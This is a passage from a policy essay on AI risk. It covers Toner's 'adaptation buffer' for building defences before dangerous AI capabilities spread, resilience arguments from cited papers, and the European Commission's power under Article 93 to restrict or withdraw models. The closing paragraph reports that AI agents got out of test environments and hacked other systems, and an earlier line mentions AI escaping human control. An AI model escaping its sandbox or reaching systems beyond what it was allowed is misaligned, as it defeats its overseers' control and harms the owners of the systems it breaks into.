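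Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous AI ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defences. The buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee what criminals will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available. Governments and companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, use the best models for defence, and help infrastructure operators improve their security. Toner presents these measures as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

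Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models somewhat, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Open models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If researchers could also predict a new ability six months before any model had it, defenders would have 10 to 13 months to prepare. A software company could repair a great deal in that time, but a water utility still dealing with decisions from the 1990s could not, so it would need to start on general protections before anyone predicted a specific threat.

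Toner acknowledges that this may fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer. She also doesn't expect adaptation to help much against AI systems that escape human control.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and conclude that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central" to managing AI risks. Making models behave well would be only one defence among many. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as more companies build them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

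According to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. Whether the money makes society more resilient depends on how fast the foundation spends it and on what.

Kapoor and colleagues also believe that people and organisations change slowly, which is a problem for their own proposal. The habits that delay a hospital's adoption of AI will also delay its defences against AI, while a criminal gang can adopt AI without a procurement process. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious institutional reform, but that is slow too. Resilience also shifts part of the burden of a dangerous release from the developer to everyone who has to prepare for it.

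These are reasons to start early and to make developers pay a share, but resilience is no less necessary. Where weights are already public, it is almost the only defence left. It works best when people other than the developer do most of the work early. A company that finds a dangerous ability in testing can therefore help them most by telling them months before release.

### Europe's power to restrict a model

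If developers release a faulty model anyway, a government may have to act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. It can fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first and can make the provider's promises binding.

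That article has no exemption for models that many firms rely on. In practice, though, the Commission would have to show that a measure was necessary and appropriate, and disruption to thousands of businesses would count against the measure. How far the Commission could go depends on what it wanted to remove.

The Commission could probably order a company to withdraw one version of a hosted model within days, if an earlier version was safe and still available. The suspension of Fable 5 was harsher, yet customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Removing all of one supplier's models would be much harder. The Pentagon took just over seven months to do so, and many European firms would need at least as long. The Commission could bar new customers and high-risk uses immediately, and give existing customers a deadline to stop using the models. Removing a general capability, such as AI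 that writes software, from every European firm is very hard to imagine.

The Commission could stop a provider from distributing an open-weight model in Europe, but it could not retrieve copies people already had.

The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is therefore strongest soon after release and weakens as firms come to rely on the model. Providers know this, and may take the threat of withdrawal less seriously once they have enough customers. Exit plans would help restore that power, because a regulator can more easily order a withdrawal that customers have rehearsed. The Commission could ask large users in essential services to have such plans in advance.

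Its first major test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission has little power over a model before release, when stopping it would disrupt the fewest people.
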